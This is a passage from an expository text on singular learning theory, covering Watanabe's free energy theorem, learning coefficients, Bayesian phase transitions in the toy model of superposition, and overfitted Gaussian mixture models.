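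The poles also determine the volume V(ε). A term cε^λ in the volume contributes cλ/(z + λ) to the zeta function, so each power of ε corresponds to a pole. For a²b⁴, splitting the zeta function into partial fractions gives 2/(4z + 1) − 1/(2z + 1). They correspond to the two terms of the prior probability 2ε^(1/4) − √ε, which is the area from the previous section divided by 4.

Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research*, traces this function to Israel Gelfand and notes that all its poles are real and negative. The learning coefficient λ is always rational.

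### Why the choice of coordinates does not matter

A substitution w = g(u) leaves an integral unchanged if the prior density is multiplied by the Jacobian. The zeta function is an integral, so its poles are the same in every coordinate system, and every resolution gives the same λ and m. The same argument applies to smooth, invertible changes of coordinates, under which Lau and colleagues proved that the local coefficient is invariant.

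Invariance matters because of an objection to measuring a network's simplicity by the flatness of its loss. Laurent Dinh and colleagues, in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017), pointed out that rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the function that the network computes. For example, suppose a unit outputs a·max(0, bx) and the loss is ½(ab − 1)², which is minimized when ab = 1. At any such minimum, the nonzero eigenvalue of the Hessian is a² + b². It is 2 at a = b = 1 and about 100 at a = 10, b = 0.1, although both settings give the same output for every input.

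The local learning coefficient λ is 1/2 at both settings. Multiplying a by 10 and dividing b by 10 is a smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse, and it leaves the loss unchanged, so λ, the exponent in the volume law, must stay the same. This answers the objection for λ. The constant in the volume law does change, because the strip of near-optimal parameters is about seven times narrower at the second setting. Within small balls of equal size and under a uniform prior, this adds about 2 to the local free energy at any large n, so a measurement at finite n can still be sensitive to scale.

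The inverse must be smooth as well. Setting w = u³, whose inverse is not smooth at 0, turns w² into u⁶. With the Jacobian 3u² included, the exponent is (2 + 1)/6 = 1/2, as before. A uniform prior on u omits this factor and gives 1/6.

Parameters that compute the same function can have different local learning coefficients, even though λ is invariant under smooth changes of coordinates. In the two-unit tanh network whose true function is 2 tanh(x), an exact fit with a₂ = 0 and b₂ not equal to 0, 1 or −1 has three quadratic directions and one free direction, so its local coefficient is 3/2. An exact fit with b₁ = b₂ = 1 and both output weights nonzero has two quadratic directions, one quartic direction and one free direction, so its local coefficient is 5/4. Because these coefficients differ, no smooth change of coordinates that preserves the loss can map one neighbourhood to the other.

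### What random data add

So far we have used the expected loss. With real data we have the empirical loss L_n(w), and its excess over the value at the optimum w₀ is K_n(w) = L_n(w) − L_n(w₀). This excess is the average over the examples of the log-likelihood ratio f(x, w) = log(p(x | w₀)/p(x | w)), whose expected value is K(w). The noise in this average shrinks near the optimal set, and the proof depends on how fast it shrinks.

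Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, writes nK_n as nK minus √(nK) times a standardised noise term. The difficulty is that this noise term becomes 0/0 on the optimal set. Suppose each observation is a pair of numbers y₁ and y₂ with true means of zero and unit Gaussian noise, and the model has means a and b. Then

f = ½(a² + b²) − ay₁ − by₂ and K = ½(a² + b²).

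Dividing the random part, ay₁ + by₂, by √K gives √2(y₁ cos θ + y₂ sin θ), where θ is the direction of (a, b) from the origin. The limit at the origin depends on the direction of approach, so the ratio has no value there.

The blow-up a = u, b = uv removes the ambiguity. It turns f into

u[½u(1 + v²) − y₁ − vy₂],

and at u = 0 the bracket has a definite value for every slope v. The new coordinates thus separate the directions that met at the origin.

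For a general model, *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* writes f as u₁^(k₁) ⋯ u_d^(k_d) times a function that is analytic in u. The product in front is the square root of K, up to sign, so the noise shrinks in proportion to √K. With t = nK, the exponent in the posterior integral becomes

−nK_n = −t + √t·ξ_n(u),

where ξ_n is a standardised sum over the examples and includes the sign. As n grows, it approaches a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. Because the parameter set is compact, there is a bound M, independent of n, that |ξ_n| stays below everywhere with probability as close to one as desired.

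The noise has only a bounded effect, because √t·M is at most t/2 + M²/2. The exponent therefore lies between −3t/2 − M²/2 and −t/2 + M²/2. This puts the random integral between exp(−M²/2)·Z(3n/2) and exp(M²/2)·Z(n/2), where Z is the noise-free integral of the previous section. For large n, both bounds are constant multiples of n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1), and the constants add only a bounded term to minus the logarithm of the integral.

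### The free energy theorem

Restoring the factor exp(−nL_n(w₀)) gives Watanabe's theorem:

F_n = nL_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_p(1).

The O_p(1) term is random but bounded in probability, meaning that for any ε > 0, there is a fixed bound that its absolute value exceeds with probability at most ε for all large n. For regular models, λ = d/2 and m = 1, and the formula reduces to the classical one.

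Levine adds that the remainder converges in distribution. In the regular case, the limit is a constant minus half a chi-squared variable (the sum of the squares of d standard normal variables) with d degrees of freedom. In a singular model, the limit depends on the Gaussian process and is generally not normal. The remainder is bounded as n grows but not as d grows. For example, half a chi-squared variable with 1,000 degrees of freedom has mean 500.

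The formula also holds inside a single basin. Restrict the integral to a neighbourhood B, and let w_B be a parameter with the lowest expected loss there. Then

F_n(B) = nL_n(w_B) + λ_B log n − (m_B − 1) log log n + O_p(1),

where λ_B and m_B are the local coefficient and multiplicity. Watanabe recovers the whole free energy by splitting the prior into finitely many pieces, one for each region. With R regions, the total lies between the smallest regional free energy and that value minus log R, so to leading order it equals the smallest one.

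For a basin that does not contain a perfect fit, the theorem's conditions, given below, have to hold relative to w_B. Watanabe's own statement for such basins is weaker, with a remainder of order log log n.

### From free energy to prediction

The same coefficient governs how well a Bayesian learner predicts new data. The learner averages p(x | w) over the posterior, and the generalisation error G_n is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth to this average. If the model can represent the truth, then

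E[G_n] = λ/n + o(1/n),

where o(1/n) stands for terms that become negligible compared with 1/n.

The free energy formula suggests why. Free energy is minus the log-probability of all the data, so its expected increase from n to n + 1 examples is the expected loss on the new example. Subtracting the entropy of the truth from that loss leaves E[G_n]. The term λ log n increases by about λ/n at each step. The bounded term might also change by order 1/n, so this argument is not quite a proof, but Watanabe proved the result. For the two-unit tanh network with a true function of zero, λ = 2/3, so the expected error at 1,000 examples is about 0.00067. A regular model with four parameters would have an error of 0.002.

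The training loss also depends on the singular fluctuation, ν. *Dead Directions* (2026) gives the expected loss of the posterior average on its own training data as L(w₀) + (λ − 2ν)/n. The expected gap between generalisation and training loss is therefore 2ν/n. In a regular model that contains the true distribution, ν and λ both equal d/2, but they can differ in singular models. The gap can be estimated without knowing λ or ν by computing the posterior variance of each training example's log-likelihood and averaging these variances. Adding this average to the training loss gives the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC).

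These results describe the posterior average, whereas ordinary training returns a single parameter. The distinction hardly matters in a regular model, because the best-fitting parameter also has an expected error of d/(2n) to leading order. It does matter in a singular model, where the best fit maximises −t + √t·ξ. This happens at t = ξ²/4, at the point on the optimal set where the noise is most favourable. The expected error of the best fit is about 1/(4n) times the expected maximum of ξ² over points where √t·ξ can be positive. This maximum depends on how many different ways the model can fit noise, which λ does not measure.

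In the one-unit network a tanh(bx) with a true function of zero, fixing b at a nonzero value gives a regular one-parameter model with a best-fit error of 1/(2n). If b is free, fitting also adjusts the shape of tanh(bx) to the noise, so the error is larger. Widening the allowed range of b increases the error further, while λ stays at 1/2. If the parameter set is unbounded, the maximum may not have a finite limit. John Hartigan showed in 1985 that this happens for normal mixtures.

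### Testing the conditions

The theorem requires a compact parameter set whose boundary is defined by analytic functions, and a prior that is the product of an analytic function and a positive smooth function. The bound λ ≤ d/2 holds only if the prior is positive on the optimal set. For example, if K = w² and the prior is proportional to w² near the optimum, then h = 2 and λ = 3/2, which is above d/2 = 1/2.

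The log-likelihood ratio must be analytic in w, with coefficients that have enough finite moments. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* assumes six. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, state a version of the theorem that needs only two, plus a condition on the tails. Finally, there must be a constant c such that E[f²] ≤ cK near the optimal set. This condition, called relatively finite variance, ensures that the noise shrinks as fast as √K.

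ReLU networks break the analyticity condition because max(0, x) has a kink. One example is the unit a·max(0, bx) with inputs between 0 and 1, a true function of zero, and a uniform prior on the square [−1, 1]². When b is positive, K = a²b²/6. When b is negative, the unit outputs zero for every input, so K = 0 on half of the square. An analytic function that is zero on half of the square must be zero on all of it, so K is not analytic and the theorem does not apply.

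In this example, half of the prior fits the truth exactly, so F_n exceeds nL_n(w₀) by at most log 2, which still matches the formula with λ = 0. Watanabe extends the theory to losses that are an analytic function times any positive function, and his later review lists exact learning coefficients for deep convolutional ReLU networks. Many transformers avoid the problem because they use analytic activation functions such as GELU and SiLU.

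### Truths outside the model

Relatively finite variance holds whenever the model can represent the truth. In that case exp(−f) has expected value 1, so K = E[f] = E[f + exp(−f) − 1]. For small f, the expression in brackets is about f²/2, so K is about half of E[f²].

When the truth lies outside the model, K in these formulas means the excess divergence over the smallest achievable value, and the condition can fail. Troiani and Murfet point out that the condition requires all optimal parameters to give the same distribution. Suppose a model of points in the plane places unit Gaussian noise around a point on the unit circle, with the angle as its only parameter, while the true mean is the centre of the circle. Every angle fits equally well but gives a different distribution, so the condition fails. The volume of optimal parameters does not shrink, and the formula would suggest no penalty.

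However, the average of the observations falls slightly away from the centre, so the likelihood is highest at the angle that points towards that average. The log-likelihood there exceeds its value at a perpendicular angle by an amount of order √n, which averages about 125 at 10,000 examples. For most fixed angles, the free energy therefore differs from nL_n at that angle by far more than log n.

In 2010, Watanabe extended the theorem to true distributions outside the model, provided they satisfy the variance condition. When the true distribution is outside the model, a regular optimum is enough to guarantee the condition, but if the optimum is singular, the condition has to be checked case by case. Nobody has the description of the true distribution needed to check it for a large network trained on text or images.

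### More parameters than examples

The theorem holds the number of parameters d fixed as n grows, but many networks have more parameters than training examples. In that case the formula can fail badly even for linear regression, which is a regular model. One example is a regression with a million weights, standard normal priors on the weights, unit noise, and inputs whose squared length averages a million. The true weights are all zero, and there are 1,000 training examples.

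The formula gives a penalty of (d/2) log n, or about 3.45 million. The exact free energy of this model exceeds nL_n(w₀) by at most (n/2) log(1 + d), or about 6,900. A thousand examples can constrain at most a thousand directions in weight space, so the other 999,000 add nothing to the penalty. The formula becomes accurate only once there are many more examples than weights.

Suzuki and colleagues state this limitation for their model of test answers. Their results apply to a fixed set of questions and test-takers, observed repeatedly, and do not directly cover the usual case in which the number of test-takers grows. Watanabe likewise writes that even a huge sample is far from infinite for a deep network.

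One reply is that the theory does not need the limiting exponent. Without sampling noise, the integral that links the free energy to the volume V(ε) holds at every n, so the slope of log V against log ε near ε = 1/n acts as an effective coefficient. For a²b², that slope is about 0.44 at ε = 10⁻⁶, compared with λ = 1/2. For a trained network, researchers can estimate a local coefficient by sampling at the n they have, but the estimate may differ from the exact λ in the same way.

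Other work replaces the limit with explicit bounds. *Evidence bounds in singular models* (2020) bounds the free energy at finite n for models whose K is already a product of powers. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* aims for a more general framework, partly because checking Watanabe's conditions often requires a change of coordinates that is hard to find. Neither approach gives a limit theorem for networks that grow with their data. Physicists study large systems by letting the number of components go to infinity, but Watanabe doubts that such a limit exists for layered networks with complex singularities and leaves their large-scale behaviour as an open problem.

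## Competing basins: when more data changes the preferred solution

The difference between two basins' free energies is the logarithm of their posterior odds, so we can use it to calculate how much data it takes before a better-fitting basin becomes more probable than a simpler one.

### The odds formula

Let A be the simpler basin, with local coefficient λ_A and lowest expected loss L_A. Let B be a basin with a larger coefficient λ_B and a loss L_B that is equal or lower. Write Δλ = λ_B − λ_A and ΔL = L_A − L_B. To leading order,

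log-odds of A over B = F_n(B) − F_n(A) ≈ Δλ log n − nΔL.

If the two losses are equal, the odds in favour of A grow like n^(Δλ). With Δλ = 5, each doubling of the data multiplies them by 32. If A has the higher loss, it leads only while

n / log n < Δλ/ΔL.

Suppose that ΔL = 0.01 and Δλ = 5, so that the right-hand side is 500:

| n | Δλ log n | nΔL | Log-odds for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.0 | 1.0 | 22.0 |
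| 500 | 31.1 | 5.0 | 26.1 |
| 1,000 | 34.5 | 10.0 | 24.5 |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 0.0 |
| 10,000 | 46.1 | 100.0 | −53.9 |

At a thousand examples the odds favour the simpler basin, A, by about 45 billion to one, and at ten thousand they favour the other basin by far more. Each new example lowers A's log odds by ΔL and raises them by about Δλ/n, so A's lead peaks at n = Δλ/ΔL = 500 and then shrinks. The switch is fairly abrupt, with the odds going from ten to one for A at about 3,900 examples to ten to one against it at about 4,430.

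In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) call such a switch a Bayesian phase transition. They call it global if it changes which basin holds the most posterior mass, and local if it only changes which of two basins, possibly both minor, holds more.

When there are three or more basins, some may never have the lowest free energy at any n. Dividing the leading terms of the free energy by log n gives (n/log n)L + λ, so the weight on the loss L rises with n. With three basins, the one of intermediate complexity has the lowest free energy at some n only if moving to it from the simplest basin lowers the loss by more, per unit of λ, than moving from it to the most complex one. Otherwise, the posterior shifts directly from the simplest basin to the most complex one as n grows.

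### Constants and sampling noise

The bounded terms of the free energy can move the switch substantially. In the example above, a constant of 10 in favour of A delays the switch to about 5,290 examples, and the same constant in favour of B brings it forward to about 3,000. The multiplicity m has a smaller effect. At n = 4,170, log log n is 2.1, so a difference of one in m moves the switch by about 240 examples.

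Liam Carroll's series *Distilling Singular Learning Theory* gives a one-parameter example with loss K(w) = (w + 1)²(w − 1)⁴ and a uniform prior on [−2, 2]. The loss is zero at w = −1, where it is approximately 16(w + 1)², and at w = 1, where it is approximately 4(w − 1)⁴. The local learning coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4 respectively. Integrating e^(−nK) with each approximation gives posterior odds of about 2.89 n^(1/4) in favour of w = 1, or about 9 to 1 at n = 100 examples and 29 to 1 at n = 10,000.

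Carroll then changes the formula so that the minimum at w = 1 has a loss of 0.1. He finds numerically that the posterior prefers this minimum until n is about 17, and he attributes the preference to its smaller coefficient. However, the change also makes the minimum quadratic, with a second derivative of 1.48 compared with 45.6 at the other minimum, so both coefficients are 1/2. The preference comes instead from the difference in curvature, which adds a constant ½ log(45.6/1.48) = 1.71 to the log-odds in favour of w = 1. The loss term 0.1n cancels this constant at n = 17.

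If the two minima keep the shapes 16(w + 1)² and 4(w − 1)⁴ but the quartic one is raised by 0.01, the log-odds in its favour are about 1.06 + ¼ log n − 0.01n. The odds favour the quartic minimum by 5 to 1 at 25 examples, are even at about 244, and favour the quadratic one by more than 1,000 to 1 at 1,000. Without the constant 1.06, the formula would put the switch at 120 examples, about half the correct value.

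The odds formula also uses the expected loss in place of the empirical loss. If both basins compute the same function, they have the same likelihood on every data set, so this substitution doesn't affect the odds. If they compute different functions, the difference nL_n(w_A) − nL_n(w_B) varies around nΔL with standard deviation σ√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the difference on a single example. When B matches the truth exactly and ΔL is small, σ² is about 2ΔL. For ΔL = 0.01, σ is about 0.14, so the standard deviation of the total difference is about 9 at n = 4,170, enough to move the switch by about a thousand examples in either direction.

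When neither basin matches the truth, σ can be much larger relative to ΔL. Two such basins may have equal losses but compute different functions, like the angles on the circle in the previous section. Their odds do not follow the n^(Δλ) law, because σ√n eventually outgrows Δλ log n.

The free energy formula is a large-n approximation, so Chen and colleagues tested experimentally how accurate it is at the n where a switch happens. They used a network small enough that they could sample the posterior and compute some of the coefficients exactly.

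### A network whose solutions are polygons

Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the toy model of superposition in 2022. Superposition means storing more features than a network has dimensions to store them in. In the version that Chen and colleagues studied most closely, the input x has six coordinates, or features. The network compresses them to two numbers and tries to reconstruct all six:

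f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

W is a 2×6 matrix and b is a vector of six biases, so the model has 18 parameters. Each input has one nonzero feature, chosen at random, with a strength μ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

Each column W_i is an arrow in the plane that represents one feature. When feature i is on at strength μ, output j equals max(0, μ W_i·W_j + b_j). In a perfect reconstruction, output i equals μ and all other outputs are zero. Four arrows of length 1, spaced 90° apart, achieve this for four features when the biases are zero, because the dot product of any two different arrows is 0 or −1. A fifth arrow would be less than 90° from another one, so each of those two features would leak into the other's output.

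A negative bias can suppress weak leaks. In the best regular pentagon, the arrows have length 1.17 and the biases are −0.28. A feature at strength μ leaks max(0, 0.42μ − 0.28) into each neighbour's output, so nothing leaks until μ exceeds two thirds. The bias also lowers the correct output, and making the arrows longer than 1 partly compensates. The regular hexagon has more leakage to suppress, so it needs biases of −0.62 and arrows of length 1.32.

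These polygons are critical points of the loss, where its gradient is zero, and symmetry explains most of this. In a regular polygon with all six arrows in use, every arrow is in the same position relative to the others. The derivative of the loss is therefore the same for every length, the same for every bias and the same for every angle between neighbours. Because the angles must add up to 360°, widening one narrows another, and their equal derivatives cancel. This leaves two equations, one for the common length and one for the common bias, which Chen and colleagues solved by computer algebra for polygons with five to eight corners.

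If a polygon has fewer corners than there are features, the features without a corner have arrows of length zero and negative biases. Their outputs are zero for every input and stay zero under small changes to these arrows and biases. The gradient in those directions is also zero, so a pentagon is still a critical point when there are six features.

Chen and colleagues also use plus and minus signs to label variants. A plus sign marks each leftover output with a bias of +1/12 instead of a negative bias. Such an output is the same small positive number for every input, which gives a slightly lower loss than always outputting zero. A minus sign marks each of a square's corners whose bias is so negative that its output is always zero. Altogether they list 18 families of critical points for six features.

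### Losses and coefficients

For three of these solutions, the local coefficient follows from counting parameters. Near the hexagon, only rotating all the arrows together leaves the loss unchanged. The loss is quadratic in the other 17 directions, so λ = 17/2. In the pentagon, the leftover arrow and its bias are also free, which leaves three fewer quadratic directions and gives λ = 7. In the 5⁺ solution, the leftover bias must be exactly 1/12 and the leftover arrow must be zero, so λ is again 17/2.

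| Solution | Features stored | Loss L | λ | Half the squared length of w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square (4) | 4 | 0.1111 | 5.3 (estimate) | 2.00 |
| 4⁺ | 4 | 0.1042 | 5.8 (estimate) | 2.00 |
| Pentagon (5) | 5 | 0.0687 | 7 | 3.62 |
| 5⁺ | 5 | 0.0618 | 8.5 | 3.63 |
| Hexagon (6) | 6 | 0.0482 | 8.5 | 6.38 |

The last column matters because the prior is a standard normal distribution on every parameter. A solution with longer arrows has a lower prior density, which adds half the squared length of its parameter vector to its free energy.

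The coefficients for the squares are estimates because Watanabe's theorem requires an analytic loss, and the loss is not analytic at the squares. Two arrows at exactly 90° sit on the boundary between leaking and not leaking, so the second derivatives depend on the direction of approach. Chen and colleagues estimated these coefficients by local sampling, which a later section describes. For the pentagon, 5⁺ and the hexagon, the same method gave 7.7, 9.9 and 9.0, which are somewhat too high.

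According to these values, 5⁺ should never lead. It is as complex as the hexagon and has a higher loss. Its shorter arrows give it an advantage over the hexagon below about 200 examples, but at those sizes the pentagon is ahead of both. The main predicted switch is from the pentagon to the hexagon. Here ΔL = 0.02055, Δλ = 1.5, and the prior adds 2.75 in favour of the pentagon. Setting

0.02055n = 1.5 log n + 2.75

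gives n = 601. Without the prior term, the answer would be about 445.

### Sampling the posterior

To find where the switch happens, Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior at a range of values of n. They used the No-U-Turn Sampler, a standard Markov chain method that uses the gradient of the log-posterior to make long moves. For each n they generated ten data sets. On each data set they ran six chains from random starting points for 5,000 steps after a warm-up of 500, and kept every tenth draw, which gave 3,000 draws per data set. They classified each draw by the number of corners in the outline of its six arrows and by the number of positive biases. They also inspected clusters of draws by eye to check that they were close to the known polygons.

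The pentagon held the most posterior mass until the hexagon overtook it between about 600 and 700 examples. At 1,000 examples the hexagon was dominant, the pentagon second and 5⁺ a distant third. Below 400 examples the draws spread out and became hard to classify, so Chen and colleagues advise against reading much into the match between theory and experiment in that range.

They repeated the experiment with fewer features. With four features, the square reconstructs everything perfectly and should lead at every n, and it did. With five features, the posterior moved from the square to the pentagon, and 4⁺ never led even though its loss is lower than the square's. The rule for three basins predicts this, because moving from the square to 4⁺ lowers the loss much less per unit increase in λ than moving from 4⁺ to the pentagon.

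The order of these changes is good evidence for the theory, but the close agreement on 601 is weaker evidence than it looks. The two polygons' loss functions imply that the difference in their loss on a single example has a standard deviation of about 0.17. Over 600 examples, the total difference has a standard deviation of about 4.2, and this sampling noise would move the switch by about 230 examples from one data set to another. The posterior can also favour whichever pentagon leaves out the feature that happened to be rarest or faintest in the sample. This gives the pentagon an advantage on every data set, which the calculation of 601 does not include.

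The paper also has an unresolved factor of ½. The likelihood that Chen and colleagues print, and say they gave to the sampler, is proportional to exp(−½‖x − f(x)‖²). The loss per example should then be half the L in the table, but the calculation that gives 601 uses the full L. With halved losses, the same equation gives a switch near 1,320, well outside the observed range. Either the sampler used a likelihood without the ½, or the constants that the calculation leaves out make up the difference.

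At up to about 1,000 examples, the sampler's chains moved freely between polygons. At 4,000, most of them stayed near the polygon where they had started, so the proportions reflected the starting points more than the posterior. A sharper posterior is harder to explore, so this kind of direct test is limited to fairly small data sets.

### What gradient descent did

Chen and colleagues also trained the same network with SGD, using 1,000 training examples, batches of 20 and a learning rate of 0.005. In one set of experiments, they trained for 4,500 epochs, starting from a square with a little noise added so that training would pass through solutions with high loss. Most of the 30 random seeds produced no transition between critical points, and the appendix plots seven that did. In another set, they started 400 runs at samples from the posterior at n = 100.

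In both sets, the loss stayed on plateaus for long periods and then dropped suddenly. The plateaus were at the loss values of the polygons and their variants. The longest sequence of transitions was

4⁺⁺⁻ → 4⁺ → 5 → 5⁺,

with losses of about 0.153, 0.104, 0.069 and 0.062. The estimated local coefficients of these four solutions are 4.1, 5.8, 7.7 and 9.9. Plotted against training time, the loss goes down in steps while the estimated coefficient goes up in steps, a pattern that Chen and colleagues call "opposing staircases". The estimates taken during training are rough. At the most degenerate solutions some of them were negative, which is impossible for a true coefficient, because the sampler escaped to a region of lower loss.

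The posterior has most of its mass near the same family of polygons where SGD spends most of its time. Both move from solutions with high loss and low complexity to ones with lower loss and higher complexity.

The posterior and SGD don't go through all the same transitions. The clearest switch in the posterior, from the pentagon to the hexagon, never appeared in an SGD run. Chen and colleagues suggest that SGD may be able to make this switch but with a low probability at each step. The flatness of the pentagon could explain why. Once the leftover bias is well below zero and the leftover arrow is short, the gradient with respect to both is exactly zero on every training example, so no gradient pushes SGD to grow a sixth arrow. A posterior sampler can still drift through this flat region and eventually out of it.

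The last step of the SGD sequence, from the pentagon to 5⁺, goes against the posterior. At 1,000 examples, the number SGD was using, the odds formula favours the pentagon over 5⁺ by about 30 to 1, and the hexagon over both by a wide margin. Training this network for longer on a fixed data set therefore does not have the same effect as giving a Bayesian learner more data.

Chen and colleagues connect the two processes through the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, whenever SGD moves from one critical point to another, the posterior moves between the same two at some sample size. They compared free energy curves for every SGD transition they had seen and found a matching posterior transition for most. Two transitions between high-loss variants of the square were inconclusive because their predicted switches occur at small n, where the result depends heavily on the constants.

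The estimates of λ also affect these comparisons. For the step from 4⁺ to the pentagon, Chen and colleagues take Δλ = 2, close to the difference between the two estimates, and predict a switch at about 380 examples. Using the pentagon's exact coefficient of 7 instead of its estimate reduces Δλ to 1.24 and moves the switch to about 240 examples.

The hypothesis is also easier to satisfy than it may sound. If the constants are negligible, any step that lowers the loss and raises λ has a Bayesian counterpart at some n, even if that counterpart is only a local transition between two minor solutions. For instance, the posterior's preference between the pentagon and 5⁺ should switch at about 1,590 examples, when the hexagon already holds almost all of the posterior. The SGD runs therefore test, in effect, whether the coefficient rises each time the loss falls. It did in every transition observed,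 but these all came from a single small network whose training often started from a point chosen to produce transitions.

### Later work on the same model

Susan Wei, a co-author, lists the paper by Chen and colleagues as a preprint on her website. At least one other group reports reproducing the results, in an informal online post titled *Toy Models of Superposition*, before going on to other settings. The group varied the sparsity, which determines how many features tend to be on at once, and tracked the loss and the estimated local coefficient over training from two kinds of square starting point. They describe the project as far from complete and have stopped working on it. A reply under *Growth and Form in a Toy Model of Superposition*, a summary of the original study, describes the training stages as robust and likely to recur in runs that start from 4⁺⁺⁻, which supports the SGD sequence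 for that starting point only.

More recent papers rely on the study's Bayesian results but are cautious about what it says of SGD training. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) cites the study as verification of the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, and calls the link to stages in SGD training conjectural. Levine lists "Opposing staircases" among the open problems for mathematicians.

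## A Gaussian mixture with one component too many

The polygons in the toy network differ in loss, so more data eventually favours the better fit. A mixture model with a spare component has two types of solution that both fit perfectly, and the choice between them depends only on volume and on the prior. The smallest example is

p(x) = (1 − a) N(b, 1) + a N(c, 1),

a blend of two normal distributions with variance 1. The second has weight a, between 0 and 1, and the means b and c are free. Statisticians use such models to look for groups in data, usually without knowing how many groups there are. Suppose that the data actually come from a single standard normal distribution.

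The model can match this distribution in two ways. It can merge the components by setting b = c = 0, and the weight a then has no effect. Or it can give one component zero weight by setting a = 0 and b = 0, so that c has no effect. (Setting a = 1 and c = 0 is the same solution with the labels swapped.) Both solutions have a smaller learning coefficient than a regular model with three parameters, which would have λ = 3/2.

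### Two coefficients from one loss

Let s = (1 − a)b + ac be the mean of the mixture and t = c − b the gap between the components. The variance of the mixture is 1 + a(1 − a)t². When the gap is small, the mixture differs from a standard normal mainly in its mean and variance, and expanding the divergence gives

K ≈ ½s² + ¼a²(1 − a)²t⁴.

For any fixed a, replacing b and c by s and t leaves areas unchanged, so we can measure volumes in the new coordinates.

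At a merged solution, a is strictly between 0 and 1 and both s and t are near zero. Up to constant factors, K is s² + t⁴. The two terms share no parameters, so their coefficients add to give λ = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. The gap t enters as a fourth power because separating the two means while keeping the overall mean at zero changes the variance only in proportion to t².

At an emptied solution, a is small but t is not. The skewness and higher moments also matter here, but they change K by at most a constant factor if the means are bounded, so K behaves like s² + a². With a uniform prior on the weight, λ = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. The restriction a ≥ 0 halves the volume but doesn't change the exponent.

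The two sets of solutions meet where a, b and c are all zero. Near that point, K behaves like s² + a²t⁴, whose second term has the same form as a²b⁴ from the hand-worked examples. The coefficient there is 3/4, the same as for the merged solutions. Under a uniform prior, the whole model therefore has m = 1 and λ = 3/4, which is half the λ its parameter count suggests. The odds of merging the two components rather than emptying one grow like n^(1/4).

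With n = 10,000 examples, a divergence of 1/n allows the overall mean to be off by about 0.014. The same divergence allows two components of equal weight to be 0.28 apart, or a spare component with mean 1 to hold about 2% of the weight.

Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, checked the coefficient by simulation. They used a uniform prior on the weight and independent normal priors with standard deviation 4 on the means. For sample sizes from 50 to 100, they computed the free energy of 200 data sets per sample size, using ten million draws from the prior for each data set. When the data came from one standard normal, the penalty grew by 0.81 per unit of log n, close to the predicted 0.75. When the data came from two normals with means −2 and 2, it grew by 1.49, close to the regular value of 1.5. The agreement is encouraging for such small samples,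 although log n varies by only 0.7 over that range.

### How the prior on the weight changes the winner

The Dirichlet distribution is a common prior for mixture weights. With two components and the same parameter α for both, its density at weights a and 1 − a is proportional to a^(α−1)(1 − a)^(α−1). Setting α = 1 gives the uniform prior. As either weight approaches zero, the density goes to infinity if α < 1 and to zero if α > 1.

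Under this prior, the probability that a is below a small number δ is proportional to δ^α. The condition a² ≤ ε means δ = √ε, so the weight contributes α/2 to the coefficient where it previously contributed 1/2. An emptied solution now has

λ = (1 + α)/2.

The pole formula gives the same result, with exponent h = α − 1. The merged solutions keep their coefficient of 3/4 because the prior density is positive and finite at every weight strictly between 0 and 1.

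| α | λ, emptied | λ, merged | Growth of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.75 | n^0.2 for emptying |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.75 | n^0.125 for emptying |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | neither gains a power of n |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | n^0.25 for merging |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | n^0.75 for merging |

The posterior empties the spare component when α is below 1/2 and merges it with another component when α is above 1/2. The whole model's learning coefficient is the smaller of the two entries. Near the threshold, the preference grows slowly with more data. With α = 0.25, a hundredfold increase in data multiplies the odds of emptying over merging by only 1.8.

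The posterior distribution of the weight shows the same threshold in another way. For a given a, the gap t can vary over a range proportional to n^(−1/4)/√(a(1 − a)), so a lopsided mixture has more room than an even one. Multiplying this range by the prior density gives a posterior density for the weight proportional to

a^(α−3/2)(1 − a)^(α−3/2).

If α is above 1/2, this density has a finite integral, and the posterior of the weight converges to it as n grows. If α is 1/2 or less, the integral diverges at both ends, and the posterior mass moves towards a = 0 and a = 1. When α = 1/2, the probability that both weights exceed 5% falls only like 1/log n.

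Even when the two components merge, the data do not determine the weight a. Under the uniform prior, the posterior density of a approaches one proportional to 1/√(a(1 − a)) as the amount of data grows. In this limit, one of the two components has a weight below 5% in about 29% of posterior draws, compared with 10% of prior draws.

Most changes to a prior, such as widening the prior on the means, affect only the bounded term of the free energy. The Dirichlet parameter α has a larger effect because it makes the density vanish or diverge on part of the optimal set. A prior on the means can do the same. If its density is proportional to (b − c)² near b = c, which discourages overlapping components, the gap b − c contributes 3/4 to λ instead of 1/4. The merged solutions then have λ = 5/4, and the posterior favours emptying a component for every α below 3/2, including α = 1, the uniform prior on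 the weights.

### The threshold for general mixtures

Rousseau and Mengersen (2011), in *Asymptotic behaviour of the posterior distribution in overfitted mixture models*, proved a general version of this result for a mixture of k components when the true distribution has only k₀. Each component has r parameters of its own, and each weight has a Dirichlet parameter α_j.

- If every α_j is below r/2, the spare components empty. For any small positive number η, their total weight is below n^(−1/2+η) with posterior probability tending to 1.
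- If every α_j is above r/2, at least two components merge and keep weights that do not vanish.

In the example above, each component has one parameter, its mean, so r = 1 and the threshold is 1/2, as calculated. The proof compares the prior mass near the two types of solution, and the exponents can be read as effective parameter counts. The k₀ true components contribute rk₀ + k₀ − 1 in both cases. Each spare component then adds α_j if it empties, or r/2 if it merges. For k = 2, k₀ = 1 and r = 1, halving the totals gives (1 + α)/2 for emptying and 3/4 for merging.

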